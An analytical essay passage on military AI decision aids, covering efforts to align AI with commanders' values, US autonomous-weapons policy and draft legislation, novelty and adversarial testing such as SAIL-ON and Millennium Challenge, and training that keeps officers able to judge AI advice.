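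Researchers first have to describe how a person decides. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) provides 62 triage scenarios for this, based partly on interviews with experts. *ALIGN* (2025) lists the six attributes they cover: following protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, utilitarianism and moral desert (the idea that people's conduct affects what they deserve). Each scenario mainly tests one attribute, and some of its choices show a high level of that attribute while others show a low level. To match a cautious medic, researchers set the target to high risk aversion and check how often the model picks the cautious option. *ALIGN* steers the model by changing its instructions, so one model can imitate several medics. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), also from the programme, applies the idea to choices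 between insurance plans.

These papers examine whether researchers can make the match. They do not settle DARPA's main question, which is whether medics would then delegate more, and the answer for medics may not hold for brigade commanders.

Even if a commander clearly trusts an AI, that does not show that delegating to it is sound. He might trust it because it shares all his habits, including one that could get his brigade destroyed. In October 1973, for example, an AI matched to Israel's senior commanders would presumably have recommended attacking.

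It probably makes sense to match an AI to a commander's values but not to the commander's beliefs. The commander should decide how many vehicles the junction is worth, and an AI that weighs losses differently would draft plans the commander has to reject. But an AI that thinks differently from the commander is more useful for working out what is destroying the vehicles, because that is a question of fact.

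*We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026) describes a survey about allocating kidneys for transplant. One option is an AI that reasons as the respondent would want to with enough time and information. A separate question is about being able to correct the AI's reasoning. When battlefield conditions change, a commander's ability to correct the AI's reasoning is probably worth more than its resemblance to how the commander would want to reason.

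### What US policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target. Under certain conditions, it permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them.

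Several of those conditions resemble the arrangement with preset limits. A weapon must complete its attack within limits on time, area and other factors that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. If the software, mission, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the approval no longer covers the weapon. This is a sensible way to handle novelty, but it relies on somebody noticing the change. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review in urgent cases, when conditions have probably just changed.

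The directive excludes systems that are not weapons. In the scenario, it would cover the vehicles' guns, though they might be exempt from senior review as supervised local defence. It would not cover separate software that told the brigade to switch on its radars. An AI could direct all the brigade's movements without falling under the directive, as long as it did not select or engage targets.

| | Autonomous weapon | Decision aid separate from any weapon |
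|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design must allow "appropriate levels" of it | The directive sets no rule |
| Reaching a limit | Stop, or get the operator's input | The directive sets no rule |
| A substantial change in conditions | New senior review, unless exempt | The directive sets no rule |
| Testing | Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | General AI policy calls for testing and robustness |

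The general policy in the last row comes from the White House memorandum of June 2026. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is close to a requirement to handle novelty. But the memorandum does not specify how much performance a system must maintain or how to measure it.

The memorandum ordered an update to the directive by early September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. CSIS wants the update to treat software that selects targets and directs weapons as a weapon in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes tightening the existing categories instead. CSIS has the better argument about influence, since a target list can determine most of a strike before any weapon moves. But its definition covers only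 software that can select and engage targets on its own, so it would leave out software that only influences a commander's decision.

Congress has considered going further. A House committee's draft would make the Pentagon write rules for AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about force, including planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Those rules would cover the radar recommendation if the staff counted it as part of using force. A Senate committee's draft focuses on weapons and military AI that people can supervise and stop. It would also require records of how systems select targets and a shared store of data on failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

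International law leaves the division of work between commander and AI mostly open. It holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where AI may be used in making them, according to a CNN report carried by the Oregon television station KTVZ.

For decision aids, then, much depends on commanders' choices. CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and in what context their forces may use an aid, and adjust those settings as conditions and the acceptable risk change. This would give an aid some of the limits that the directive imposes on a weapon.

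### Changing the rules without warning

An army could compare these arrangements by testing how each one handles surprises. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme, which began in 2019, developed a way to test AI agents like this. Ted Senator, who ran it, gave the example of a chess game in which the board grows, rooks start to move like bishops, or the aim becomes capturing all the pawns. Some teams built agents, and others designed unexpected changes to the simulated worlds used to test them, which included versions of Monopoly and Angry Birds.

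The evaluators let an agent play normally, then changed something without notice. They measured how soon it detected the change, how often it raised false alarms and how well it played afterwards. In some runs, they told the agent when the change had happened. Comparing the runs shows whether an agent failed to notice the change or noticed it but could not adapt. A headquarters could use the same design by telling only half of the staffs that the enemy has a new weapon.

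*NovPhy* (2023), by Chathura Gamage and colleagues, ran tests of this sort in an Angry Birds world where the physics could change. People did far better than the agents, and the agents that adapted generally took longer than people. This is useful evidence against the claim that people are no better than AI at handling novelty, but it is limited because the agents were much weaker than today's models and nearly everyone has a lifetime's experience of seeing objects fall over.

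### Free-playing opponents

Evaluators who design a surprise may unintentionally go easy on the system, but an opponent trying to win will not. In the summer of 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a $250 million exercise that combined simulation with live forces. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent messages by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. He sank between 16 and 19 ships, depending on the count, including an aircraft carrier.

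The controllers refloated the ships and restarted the exercise. They then restricted what Van Riper could do, for example by making him expose his air defences, and he gave up his command. The organisers restarted because thousands of troops were waiting to carry out the live part and would have had nothing to do if the fleet had stayed sunk. The simulation may also have made his attack look more effective than it would have been in a real battle. But the restart lost a chance to see how the American staff would recover from a surprise that their elaborate database, which analysed the enemy as a set of connected systems, had not predicted.

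A better rule would be to record the result, let the losing side try to recover, and only then restart for training. The opponent should also be allowed to study the AI beforehand, as the Go researchers did with KataGo. The directive and the Senate draft both call for tests against adaptive adversaries, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut the office responsible for that testing by two thirds.

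### An AI in the subordinate's place

Shattuck's method needs only small changes to test an AI. An AI agent and a human captain would work from the same battalion order and respond to the same unexpected report, such as the vehicle losses at the junction. Other officers would judge the answers without knowing which came from the AI. They would rate each answer's soundness as well as its agreement with the battalion commander, since the commander may also be wrong.

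Some captains would get the AI's recommendation first, and others would write their own assessment before the AI criticized it, so the test would compare arrangements as well as agents. It would need to be much larger than Shattuck's, which had 32 episodes in all. If one group matched the intent 53% of the time and another 70%, researchers would need about 130 independent episodes per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An AI can answer thousands of reports overnight, but commanders' time and good surprise scenarios would still be scarce.

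### Why passing the tests is not a guarantee

If an arrangement handles 300 test surprises without a failure, an army can be 95% confident that it would fail on less than about 1% of surprises from the same source, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. That estimate does not carry over to combat, because the enemy does not choose its surprises from the ones the testers used.

Testing an AI in more situations cannot by itself show how it will act in the ones left untested. Suppose one system passes every test, and a second gives the same answers on all of them but the opposite answer in one untested situation. Their scores are identical, so an army cannot use them to tell which system it has bought. Adding that situation to the tests leaves the same problem with any other untested situation. Predicting beyond the tests requires assuming that untested situations resemble tested ones in the ways that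 matter, and in a novel situation that assumption may be false.

Tests can still expose bad arrangements and show how quickly good ones recover from surprises, as long as developers can't prepare the model for those surprises in advance. Once developers have trained a model on radar-seeking missiles, testing it against another one shows little about how it handles the unfamiliar. Testers could therefore keep whole types of change secret, for instance by letting developers practise on new weapons but saving changes in the enemy's aims for the final trial. The directive partly allows for failure after testing by requiring evidence that engineers can reprogram a weapon's software quickly.

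### Practice that keeps people able to judge

Arrangements that rely on people to spot the new weapon depend on those people's attention and skill. A reliable aid can weaken both, so an army that adopts a better one may need to spend more time training without it.

In the early 2000s the US Army Research Institute developed a course called Think Like a Commander, led by James Lussier and Scott Shadrick. Officers watched a short film of a tactical problem, listed what they would consider, and compared their list with one made by experts. The same eight themes came up each time, including modelling a thinking enemy, seeing the bigger picture and preparing for contingencies. The course aimed to make these habits automatic through repetition, as athletes do when they drill a movement.

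Captains who took the course mentioned a larger share of the experts' points as they worked through the scenarios, even though they had less time for the later ones. This is good evidence that officers can learn to consider more things quickly. It is weaker evidence about how they handle novel situations, because the experts had fixed their lists in advance, and a captain who noticed something they had missed would have earned no credit for it.

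An updated course could vary the AI as well as the enemy. Officers would have no AI aid in some scenarios, a good one in others, and in the rest one whose advice was wrong because the enemy had changed its methods. They would not be told whether the aid was reliable. Instructors would score whether officers changed their minds when they should have and whether they kept good advice. If instructors scored only the first, the course might just teach officers to distrust AI.

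CSET recommends formal qualifications for people who use these aids in lethal operations, and regular certification of their units. That will be difficult if the department replaces its models within weeks of each new release. An officer's ability to assess a battle without the aid lasts longer than any model, so scoring that ability regularly is more useful. If a brigade's unaided scores fell from one exercise to the next, its commander would have a reason to shorten the time the AI may act alone.
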